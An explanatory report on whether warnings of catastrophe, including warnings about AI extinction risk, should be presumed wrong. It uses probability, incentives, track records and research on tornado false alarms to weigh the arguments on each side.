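# Should people who warn of catastrophe be presumed wrong? Track records, incentives and the AI risk debate

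## What it would mean to presume a warning wrong

A warning of catastrophe is a claim that some great harm, such as a famine, an epidemic, a war or the end of the human species, is likely enough that people should act to prevent it. Many listeners discount such claims before hearing the details. They usually argue that past warnings of this kind have mostly proved wrong, and that the people who issue them often gain money, attention or influence by doing so. Whether it is reasonable to discount a warning depends on evidence, incentives and the harm that a mistake in either direction would do. The question has lately become practical because some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now say that it could kill everyone.

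In this report, a warner is someone who says that a catastrophe is likely enough to call for action, and a reassurer is someone who says that the danger is absent or too small to act on. A warner can think the catastrophe will probably not happen. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI systems will kill all humans in roughly the next ten years at 10%, a figure that Jones (2026) quotes with scorn in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. Ten years without such a catastrophe would count only slightly against his estimate, though they would count heavily against an estimate of 90%. Besides failing to come true, a warning can be wrong because the danger is far smaller than the warner says or because the advice to act is bad.

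### Three things that people call a presumption

A presumption is a position that stands until someone brings enough evidence against it. Modern writers on the subject tend to begin with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote a textbook of rhetoric. Whately denied that presuming something means thinking it probable. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) quotes him describing a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", which an opponent must give sufficient reason to dislodge.

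People use "presume" less carefully in everyday talk. When they say that we should presume a prophet of doom wrong, they may mean that the catastrophe probably will not happen, that the warner has to prove the case before anyone else needs to answer it, or that the warning does not deserve the time it would take to examine. Jones mixes all three in a few paragraphs. He lists technology predictions that failed, complains that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over fears of extinction, offered no evidence, and objects to the press coverage that such predictions get. The mixture is persuasive, but each claim needs its own support.

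Giving a warning a low starting probability means believing that such dangers are rarely real. Only evidence can justify that belief, and further evidence should raise or lower the probability by degrees.

Bodlović (2020) describes a burden of proof broadly as a party's duty in a dialogue to support a position once an opponent challenges it. The reasons for placing this duty on one side can have little to do with probability. Godden and Walton report the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that rules of presumption are "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them". These rules serve people who must make decisions with missing or conflicting information, and their justification may be epistemic, moral or procedural. The standard example is the presumption of innocence. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) treats such legal presumptions as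 practical instructions on how a court should proceed until a party has met some evidentiary burden. If the police are careful and nine defendants in ten are guilty, the prosecutor must still, rightly, prove each case, even though it would be an error to start from a low probability of guilt.

Scientists follow a similar rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), those who claim an as yet unproven phenomenon carry the burden of proof, because scientists generally regard a false positive (finding an effect that is not there) as worse than a false negative (missing one that is). This keeps errors out of textbooks, but it can work badly when someone has to decide whether to protect people. If the first toxicological studies of a new substance suggest harm but are inconclusive, the suspicion will not enter accepted science, and an official who relies on accepted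 science alone will never take it into account. Some people would reverse the burden of proof in such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists this reversal among the procedural readings of the precautionary principle, a family of ideas that share the view that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for inaction.

Outside courts and laboratories, it is not obvious who has the authority to assign the burden of proof. The logician Alfred Sidgwick made this complaint against Whately in 1884. In ordinary argument, he thought, how much proof we should want for an assertion depends on how likely it is to be mistaken or falsified and how important it is. For warnings of catastrophe, those considerations become the warner's record, the warner's motives and the size of the stakes, which are most of what people now argue about.

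An attention filter is a rule for deciding which warnings to look into. It can be reasonable to filter out a warning even when it would be absurd to consider it improbable or demand more proof. Someone in Oslo who sees an official alert about a volcano in Java may believe every word, want no further proof, and still scroll past because they can't do anything about it. But a mistaken filter is harder to correct than the other presumptions, because someone who has filtered out a warning never sees the evidence that would have shown the mistake. Under the other presumptions, that evidence could raise the low probability or meet the burden of proof.

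Aviation provides an example of the opposite combination, in which the low probability is right but the burden and the filter are both wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which it is uncertain whether an airplane engine has a serious defect. Suppose a co-pilot reports such a suspicion, and only one in a hundred of these suspicions proves correct. A mechanic who thinks the engine is sound is very likely right. But it is better to delay the flight and find a good engine than to take off with a bad one, so it would be unreasonable to make the co-pilot prove the defect first or to discard the report unread.

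### One warning in numbers

Suppose that before anyone warns of a danger, a well-informed person would put the chance that it is real at 1%. This is the danger's prior probability. A warner then looks into it. The warner speaks up about 80% of such dangers that are real and 10% of those that are not. If the warner speaks up about this one, how likely is it to be real?

The tool for the job is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of some evidence. The chance that the danger is real and the warner speaks is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. The chance that it is unreal and the warner speaks is 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099. The probability that the danger is real, given the warning, is therefore 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), about 7.5%. Whole numbers may make this easier to see. Here are a thousand such dangers:

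| | Danger real | Danger not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner speaks up | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Warner stays silent | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The 99 are false alarms, warnings of dangers that were not there. The 2 are missed dangers. (A real danger also counts as missed if somebody warns of it and nobody listens.)

This warner is well worth having, even though about 92.5% of the warnings come to nothing. The probability of a warning is 80% when the danger is real and 10% when it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of eight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains that, for a medical test, this ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. The warning multiplies the prior odds of danger by eight, from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99, so the danger is much more likely than before but still improbable.

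The same thing happens with a drug test described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*. In a population where 3% of people use heroin, the test detects 95% of users and clears 90% of non-users. When a randomly chosen man tests positive, the probability that he is a user rises from 3% to 22.7%. The result is strong incremental evidence because it raises the probability a good deal, but the total evidence that he uses heroin remains weak.

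A list of failed warnings therefore cannot by itself show that a warner is useless. If someone warns at random about dangers of which 7.5% are real, those warnings also fail 92.5% of the time, but their likelihood ratio is 1, so they carry no information. To tell the two warners apart, we would need to know how often each stayed quiet about things that proved harmless. The useful warner's skill lies in having done so 891 times, but hardly anyone records such cases.

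The phrase "base rate", which means how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, can also mislead, because the rate depends on which claims one counts. Of all thousand dangers that somebody might allege, 1% are real, but of the 107 that the warner picked out, 7.5% are. A listener can start from either figure, but one who starts from 1% and stays there has given the warning no weight. The 7.5% comes from the record of past warnings, so it already allows for the fact that somebody is warning, and a listener who starts there should not raise the probability again for that reason.

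### When to act on a warning that is probably wrong

Suppose that a precaution would prevent the harm completely. It is worth taking if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of the precaution. If the cost is 1 and the loss is 50, in the same units, the threshold probability is 1/50, or 2%. Before the warning, the probability was 1% and the expected loss was 0.5, so the precaution was not worth taking. After the warning, the expected loss is about 3.7, so the listener should take the precaution even though the claim is more than 92% likely to be false.

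Over the thousand dangers, a listener who ignores every warning loses 500, and one who takes the precaution every time, warned or not, loses 1,000. A listener who takes it only when warned loses 107 on precautions and 100 to the two dangers the warner missed, or 207 in all. This listener wastes 99 of the 107 precautions and will look foolish most of the time, but loses far less than the other two.

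This reasoning does not justify heeding every warning. If the precaution costs 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 10%, and the same warning no longer justifies it. If it costs 1 but removes only half the loss, the threshold is 4%. Real precautions are seldom fully effective and sometimes do harm. So two people may agree about how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks the precaution would cost little and the other thinks it would be ruinous. Much of the apparent disagreement about the credibility of warners is probably disagreement about the cost of precautions.

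The probability that justifies looking into a warning is usually lower than the probability that justifies acting on it. Suppose a reliable check costs 0.1 and the danger has a probability of 1%, too low to justify the precaution itself. The check, plus the small chance of then needing the precaution, has an expected cost of 0.11, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.5, so the check is worthwhile. A low probability therefore does not justify dismissing a warning without looking into it. A shortage of reliable checks might, and for many alleged catastrophes nobody can offer one.

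### Lies, exaggerations and bent beliefs

The complaint that warners gain from their warnings alleges a conflict of interest, which is a stake in what others believe that could bend a speaker's judgement or statements. A speaker with such a stake may be in any of several states of mind. A liar thinks there is no danger but says there is. An exaggerator believes the chance of catastrophe is 5% but says 50%. A sincere speaker may say 50% and believe it, but would have arrived at 5% if a salary, a reputation or a circle of friends had not depended on the answer. This last case is motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, often without noticing.

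Liars and exaggerators say one thing in public and believe another, so an investigator may find evidence of this in their private messages or in what they do with their own money. Motivated reasoners believe what they say. Showing that a warner is sincere therefore rebuts the charge of lying but not the charge of motivated reasoning. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. That could be true even if everyone who gives them is sincerely afraid, so a commercial benefit does not show whether a warner is lying or engaged in motivated reasoning.

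Even if someone shows exactly how self-interest produced a belief, the belief may still be true. Rejecting or accepting a claim solely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If an electrician who will earn a fee for rewiring a house says that the wiring is dangerous, the fee is a reason to want a second opinion, but it doesn't affect whether the wiring is dangerous. In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. One has to show that a person is mistaken before the causes of the mistake become relevant.

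The fallacy is narrower than people who cite it sometimes suppose. If the electrician points to scorched insulation, the householder can look, and the fee is irrelevant. If the electrician only says "trust me", the householder is relying on testimony, and the speaker's honesty and judgement are part of the evidence. The likelihood ratio would fall to 1 if the electrician had a motive strong enough to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, and the probability in the earlier example would then stay at 1% rather than drop to zero. Whately saw the difficulty with experts in particular. He held that there is a fair presumption in favour of eminent people on questions in their own field, but that their bias towards whatever makes them look superior to the uninitiated creates a counter-presumption that is often as strong and sometimes stronger.

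The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus kept these matters apart when Coxon's resignation became news. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the forecast that humanity might be gone within five years, but accepts Coxon as a witness to what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon had worked at both. Neither judgment depends on whether Coxon is likeable or what he stood to gain, and Marcus also objects to people who had attacked Coxon's character and lied about his employment.

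### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In recent months, employees and leaders of the largest AI companies have voiced concern about how fast their industry is moving. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presents two opposing views of the danger. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligent AI built with present methods would go "catastrophically wrong". The sceptics it covers think such talk distracts from nearer harms and could bring in rules that favour the biggest firms, and each side has its own account of what the other stands to gain.

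An episode in December showed how hard it can be to judge a warning. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. "Do not ignore this," wrote Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. He said he had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. In a second statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said they currently saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later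 OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic, confirming that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies added that they were consulting the government on what to disclose and when.

A member of the public cannot check such a warning, and full proof might help attackers. Some of the warners also sell the technology that made the discoveries. Anyone who always puts the burden of proof on the warner would have to set the warning aside, but the rule for action may still favour heeding it. American and British officials had already set the start of 2031 as their goal for the upgrade, so for a large organisation, heeding the warning mostly means doing sooner what it would have had to do anyway.

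## The case for presuming warnings of catastrophe wrong

Most people who hold the presumption never write it down but raise it in conversation, often as a question. After a journalist described the stakes of climate change as literally "apocalyptic", two acquaintances objected that people had often prophesied the end of the world before, and asked why this prophecy was different. The journalist admitted in Salon's *The problem with predicting the end of the world* (2019) that they had a point.

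One of the fullest statements of the presumption comes from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who rejects its conclusion and takes the danger from AI seriously. In 2019 he posted a list of eight rules of thumb that count against the idea that AI systems could take over from humans. He wanted to explain why so many of his colleagues had never seriously considered the idea, and he thought that "on some level, they may be right". In a comment beneath the original post, the person who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, called six of the eight "quite compelling"; these are marked in the last column of the table.

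| Heuristic | Reasoning behind it | Among the six? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, not experts | The people voicing the concern do not work on AI | No |
| Poor record of alarmists | Every new technology has had its prophets of doom, and the world got better | Yes |
| No concrete threat model | Nobody can explain how the disaster would actually happen | Yes |
| Science fiction | The idea came from Hollywood | No |
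| Not testable | No observation could show the belief to be false | Yes |
| Too extreme | Reality tends to be more mundane than extreme predictions | Yes |
| No grounding in experience | The AI systems that researchers train are "dumb as doorknobs" | Yes |
| Too far off | Nobody can foresee the problems of future systems, so it is better to wait | Yes |

Krueger wrote these entries in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* from the viewpoint of someone who had barely encountered the arguments, and he thinks many of the entries rest on misunderstandings. For instance, a number of experts had already voiced concern by 2019. One commenter, a senior researcher in the field, called some of the entries "intentional strawmen" and said posts like this put people off the discussion. Another reader objected that Krueger stated the heuristics as facts and left his caveat to the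 end.

These complaints are fair about the entries on outsiders and science fiction, which were wrong on the facts. They are weaker against the other six, because the newsletter's writer already knew the arguments for AI risk and still became "distinctly more skeptical" because of those six. Seven years later, few people who train AI systems would call them dumb as doorknobs, and some of the loudest warnings come from inside the companies. But the objections about the poor record, the extremity and the lack of a test apply to almost any warning of catastrophe, and they overlap. An extreme claim is usually hard to test and has usually appeared in science fiction too, so a listener who treats these as three separate objections may be counting one fact three times.

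### The record of failed alarms

The journalist's acquaintances were arguing by induction that this warning would probably fail because similar warnings had failed before. The Daily Friend column *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021) cites a Wikipedia list of 190 forecasts of the apocalypse. Ten of them concerned the very distant astrophysical future, and 174 of the other 180 had already failed.

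Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next such forecast will be right. If every possible success rate seemed equally likely at the start, and all n cases so far have failed, the probability that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 174 failures that is 1/176, or about 0.6%. This would justify considerable scepticism, but not inaction if a precaution is cheap enough. The figure applies only to forecasts like those on the list, which according to the column came largely from religious zealots and conspiracy theorists, so it is a poor guide to a warning from a virologist.

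Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, makes a better inductive case because he focuses on technology. His April 2026 essay in Palladium, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, traces the history of popular fears that technology is about to destroy civilisation. He finds none in the early Industrial Revolution. Later in the nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. Such fears became popular only after the First World War, when nearly every pundit worried that new weapons would end civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do most of the damage.

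The next war brought the bombers and then the atomic bomb. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. After 1945 the public feared worldwide radiation, then nuclear winter (global cooling caused by soot from burning cities), mass starvation, exhausted resources, pollution, an uninhabitable climate and now AI. Some people gave more than one of these warnings. Paul Ehrlich, the zoologist who predicted famine in the 1970s and later lost a famous bet about metal prices, also helped organise the nuclear winter campaign.

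Landau-Taylor thinks that these fears share a life cycle. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its furthest conceivable extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then argue publicly that it could happen within a decade or two. This takes looser arguments, which the more careful authors hedge. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the hedges. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. In his view the weak point is always the step from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". One of his examples is a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world. She assumed a path of development that was simpler to analyse, though she admitted it was "relatively unrealistic".

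Rode and Fischbeck's *Apocalypse now?* (2021), a review of forecasts of climate catastrophe, gives some support to the claim that hedges get lost. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did. The forecasts most people see are therefore probably the less careful ones.

Landau-Taylor explains the cycle by arguing that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". In his account, the world wars destroyed people's faith in progress, and the mainstream view since then has been that humanity's nature is to destroy itself with technology. He argues that each new story of doom fills in the details of that view.

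If he is right, listeners should give each warning less weight. In the earlier example, the warner raised the alarm for 10% of the dangers that weren't real, and a warning raised the probability of danger from 1% to about 7.5%. If an eager audience leads people to raise the alarm for 60% of them instead, the same warning raises the probability to only 1.3%. The audience's appetite for doom makes warnings less informative without changing how common real dangers are.

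Landau-Taylor grants that people should evaluate each prediction's reasoning apart from the trend, and that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. "Surely we are closer today than in 1918," he writes. But he asks that nobody believe the latest prophecy without a complete argument, including the part that shows the danger is near. His history is limited because he picked out fears that became popular rather than sampling warnings in general. He also acknowledges that some people who feared bombing in the 1930s were right about what bombers would do to cities, even though civilisation survived.

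### More alarms than anyone can hear

A listener who thinks the track record proves little may still decline to consider the warning. Krueger points out that considering an idea takes effort, so an idea has to meet some threshold before anyone looks into it. Someone who hears out an argument about human extinction has "already conceded a significant amount of resources to it".

The arithmetic in the previous section seemed to favour investigating a warning, but it covered only one danger at a time. Suppose a listener hears a thousand such warnings in a year and has time to check fifty. The other 950 must go unexamined, although each would have been worth checking, and the listener needs a quick way to choose the fifty. There isn't time to go through all the arguments, so the listener has to rely on criteria like those on Krueger's list: who is speaking, whether similar claims have failed,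 and whether the speaker can describe how the disaster would happen.

Krueger mentions two traps in starting with the alarms that have the highest stakes. One is "privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out a possibility for attention when the evidence does not yet favour it over countless others. The other is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the cost of paying. Anyone can think up a bigger threat. If listeners gave their time to whoever claimed the most, warners would learn to claim more, and the size of a claim would no longer be informative. Listeners who discount extreme claims are harder to exploit.

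This argument applies best to people who are busy with other things, and it weakens as a warning gets closer to a person's own work. Krueger thinks machine-learning researchers should consider a well-made case from someone they know or respect, but he is less sure they have to if they have only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk. The argument also relies on a division of labour. Most people can ignore warnings about asteroids because astronomers are paid to watch for them, which would not happen if everyone ignored such warnings.

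### Claims that escape correction

Krueger's entry on testing includes the complaint that there is "no way to falsify the belief that AI will kill us all", and that such beliefs do not have a good record of matching reality. This is a weak argument if it means we should trust only what people have already verified. One commenter gave the example of a claim that putting lamb's blood on your door tonight will spare your child. You have to decide whether to do it before you can see whether it works, so requiring verification doesn't help, and the same is true of any claim about a future disaster.

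The commenter thought the lack of feedback was a better argument. Someone who forecasts rain finds out every day whether the forecast was right and can improve, but someone who works on a catastrophe that can happen only once gets no such correction, so a mistake can survive for decades. This was the main reason the commenter had stayed away from AI safety research for years, and it still seemed a major challenge after they joined the field. Rode and Fischbeck similarly say that apocalyptic forecasts have no prior history and that people observe them "only in their failure", so nobody can build up the usual record of hits and misses.

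Warners can make this worse by giving no date, or by moving the date whenever it passes, so that no observation counts against the forecast. In his Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor complains that the most scrupulous authors speak only of possible scenarios and so "are never publicly proven wrong". He mentions AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in 2025. After critics took the title for a prediction, AI 2027 added a note saying that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for human-level AI and that its members' medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. The complaint is a little unfair here, because a forecaster who is unsure ought to say so, and one whose median is 2032 will look worse with each uneventful year after that.

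A warning can be partly testable even if nobody can safely test the final catastrophe. The warner may be able to predict smaller developments that would come before it, such as what next year's AI systems will do in an experiment. It is reasonable to trust warners less if they could make such predictions and decline to.

### What false alarms cost

Acting on a false alarm wastes money and sometimes does harm, as the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 did. Many people worry more that false alarms will lead the public to ignore a real one, as the villagers do in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Something like this seems to have happened in Carnation, a town in Washington State with a siren to warn of dam failure. A resident told Nautilus that after repeated false alarms she would wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although waiting was "probably not the right decision".

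Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely in tornado warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, usually because no tornado touches down in the warned area during the stated time. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The comparison did not include how people responded to warnings, so it is an inference that they had stopped listening.

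For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews about what people had done during 17 weather events, calling households within about a month of each event. In the study, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. A false alarm rate ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

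Yet the people interviewed had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings had been false. Their ratings did not predict what they did, and it is hard to see how people could lose trust over a rate they haven't noticed. Distrust may be only part of the explanation. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of research on whether people tire of protective measures, points out that evacuating is exhausting, so people who have done it several times for nothing may be worn out. Or counties with many false alarms may differ from the others in some way the researchers did not measure. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution.

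A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), got a different answer from four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 44% said they would be more critical of it. Lim and colleagues concluded that worries about a complacent public "may be overblown". But their respondents described their own behaviour, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* covered 997 residents of Japan's Kyushu region and found that those who perceived more false alarms were less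 likely to evacuate, the reverse of the American result.

Surveys like these compare people in different places, where much else also differs. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by assigning forecasts at random. People in Britain decided over ten imaginary seasons how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. Some received accurate forecasts, with a 14% chance of a false alarm in each of the first nine seasons, and others received forecasts with a 47% chance. People who had faced more false alarms offered less for protection when a warning came, but this effect was small compared with that of the forecast itself, and they still offered more when the forecast gave a higher probability of extreme weather.

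An earlier experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, on whether to salt roads against ice, had a similar result. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants were less likely to follow advice when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate, and stating the probability made the warnings more effective.

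False alarms probably do cause some loss of trust, though less than the fable suggests, and warners can limit the loss by giving odds. It is less clear whether this applies to warnings of catastrophe. People hear tornado warnings repeatedly from a single agency and form a view of it, whereas warnings about famine, nuclear war and AI come from different people. None of these studies tested whether the public lumps those people together. If it does, each failed prediction reduces trust in other warners, which would be a good reason to make warners prove their case before they alarm anyone.

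Even for tornadoes, the research does not support issuing fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading more missed tornadoes for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in a large regional survey that missed tornadoes also reduce trust. Three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, but the official advice is still to take shelter immediately.

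The fear of raising a false alarm also does harm. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. Anyone who wants warners to be careful may welcome this hesitation, but most of the blame would fall on people who were right to speak, because a one-in-twenty danger fails to occur nineteen times in twenty.

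### Which presumption each argument supports

The record of failed alarms can justify a low starting probability for a new warning of the same kind, and the public's appetite for doom can justify raising that probability only a little when somebody speaks up. Neither can bring it to zero. When Landau-Taylor insists on a complete argument, he is imposing a burden of proof, which is different from assigning a low probability. Past failures alone do not justify that burden, because a low probability may still be high enough to act on.

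Limited attention is a reason to leave some warnings unexamined, but not to presume them false, because someone who was too busy to look into a warning has learned nothing about whether it is true. The mistake is easy to make, since a person who has dismissed many warnings without examining them may come to feel that they were all refuted.

The difficulty of testing warnings of catastrophe is a reason to place the burden of proof on the people who make them. If events won't correct a mistaken warner in time, other people have to, and they can't unless the warner explains the reasoning. The difficulty of testing is a reason to consider a warning improbable only if the track record shows that hard-to-test warnings have turned out false more often than others.

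Though the harm and expense of false alarms have no bearing on whether a danger is real, they are a reason to place the burden of proof on those who warn of it. That burden should be heavier when the precaution is expensive or harmful. Judging by the tornado research, the loss of trust from false alarms would add only a little to it.

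## The case against the presumption, and for the opposite one

People who reject the presumption disagree about what should replace it. Some think no general rule about warnings can substitute for examining the danger itself. Others think listeners need a rule, but one that favours the warner when the stakes are high enough.

### What one failed alarm proves

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander kept hearing people he respected argue that AI will turn out to be safe because people once worried about coffee, and coffee turned out to be safe. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), he considered several readings of this argument and found none of them convincing.

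The coffee story is hard to turn into a general rule that also covers the other warnings people cite in the same way. Overpopulation and global cooling are not technologies, so a rule that new technologies rarely go wrong would leave them out. The fact that the world has never ended doesn't address the fear of overpopulation either, because those who held it expected a great many deaths, not everyone's. Alexander says prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true, as with the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One reader answered that nobody had predicted these long in advance. That is a fair objection for the plague and AIDS, but plenty of people in the early 1930s expected another great war.

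The story might also be a plea for humility, since it shows that a worry can be mistaken. But this refutes only people who are completely certain the worry is justified, and few people are. Someone who doubts they will win the lottery has no reason to doubt it less after hearing about a winner.

Coffee is most plausibly meant to remind the listener of the many groundless panics they already know about, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But a different speaker could remind them of tobacco, lead in petrol and the opioid OxyContin, which people worried about too little until each had harmed a great many people. Anyone who wants the reminder to count as evidence has to show that groundless panics are more common than neglected dangers, which requires counting both. Alexander thinks that either nobody has done this or nobody could, and he admits that insisting on it would end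 most debate.

How the speaker found the example also matters. Alexander imagines someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Suppose a hundred such factors matter in a war. If the speaker was looking for points in Russia's favour, the listener learns only that Russia leads on at least one of the hundred, which anybody would have guessed. The listener learns a little more if the speaker came across the fact about the tanks by chance.

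The same reasoning applies to alarms. Suppose a listener is unsure whether 90% of past alarms were false or only 50%. A randomly chosen alarm is 1.8 times as likely to be false if the true figure is 90%, so a false one is modest evidence for the higher figure. But an advocate who can search a hundred old alarms will find a false one whichever figure is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the advocate's example is not evidence for either figure.

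Alexander found the same fault in an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a useful caution against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But scientists have also correctly called perpetual motion impossible, and on reflection he could not say why Russell's example was any better than the coffee argument.

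These objections rule out the anecdote as evidence, but a defender of the presumption may have more than an anecdote. The list of 174 failed apocalypses was at least an attempt at a full list, and Landau-Taylor's history of technological fears included an explanation of why they keep returning. Alexander's test still applies to both, so we need to know how the cases were chosen and which ones were left out.

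### Derided warnings that came true

Even the coffee example is a poor example of a false alarm. Alexander's opponents were referring to the fear that coffee houses would breed revolution, and he notes that people who met in them did help bring about the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

*The Doomers Were Right* (algon33, 2025), a pseudonymous Substack essay, extends this point to a list of warnings that people now laugh at. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did weaken people's ability to recite long poems from memory, much as Socrates had feared. The divorce rate rose sharply after governments made divorce easier, as opponents had said it would.

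The author, algon33, does not think these warners were right about everything. Most were vague and expected far more damage than occurred, and algon33 considers the benefits of the changes worth the losses. But that verdict depends on what a person values. People who prized memorised poetry lost something they cared about, while their descendants do not miss it because they never had it.

A warning of this sort combines a forecast with a judgement that the change would be bad. Later generations who call it a false alarm often reject only the judgement. For example, a weaver who said that the power loom would end his trade was correct, even if the loom also made shirts cheaper.

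The evidence in the essay is thin, however. It cites no study for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. One reader complained that picking out warnings that came true is no better than picking out ones that failed, and mentioned that the Rapture had been predicted for the previous month. Another thought that fears of moral decline have little to do with fears of extinction. Both objections seem logically right to me, and the second matters more here. The examples are a reason to check whether alarms listed as failures really failed. They can't show that warnings of catastrophe tend to be right, because few people would call any of the changes in the essay a catastrophe.

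### The adviser who always says no

In a 2022 piece, Alexander argued that even if a count showed that alarms are nearly always false, a presumption against them could do harm if the people whose job is to look for danger adopted it. His simplest example is a security guard at a shop that almost nobody wants to rob. Every noise turns out to be the wind, so the guard stops getting up to check. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he is no more useful than a rock with the words "There are no robbers" written on it.

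A longer example is set on an island whose volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting in any year, regardless of what happened the year before. The queen employs experts to watch it. The honest ones study the colour of the lava and the smell of the sulphur, which offer slight clues. The others secretly consult a rock carved with the message that the volcano is not erupting, and give that answer every time.

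An adviser who always says no has a 99.9% chance of being right in any one year. The years are independent, so the chance of being right every year is 97% over a thirty-year career and about 61% over 500 years (0.999 to the power 500). A line of advisers who never looked at the volcano would therefore probably have a perfect record after five centuries.

Honest experts cannot match this. Suppose an expert raises the alarm in 80% of years with an eruption and 5% of years without one. That expert has only about a 21% chance of getting through thirty years without a mistake.

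In the story, the queen punishes experts who raise false alarms, grumbles at those who say they are unsure, and promotes the ones who confidently tell her all is well. Her successors do the same, and after 500 years every adviser consults the rock. Then the lava looks odd, the sulphur smells different and the ground begins to shake. The advisers tell the queen not to worry, and the volcano kills everyone.

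The queens were wrong to count correct answers without considering how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose moving everybody off the island for a year does 1 unit of harm, and an eruption that catches them at home does 200. Following the rock for 500 years then does 100 units of harm on average, while following the honest expert does about 45, even though the expert is wrong far more often.

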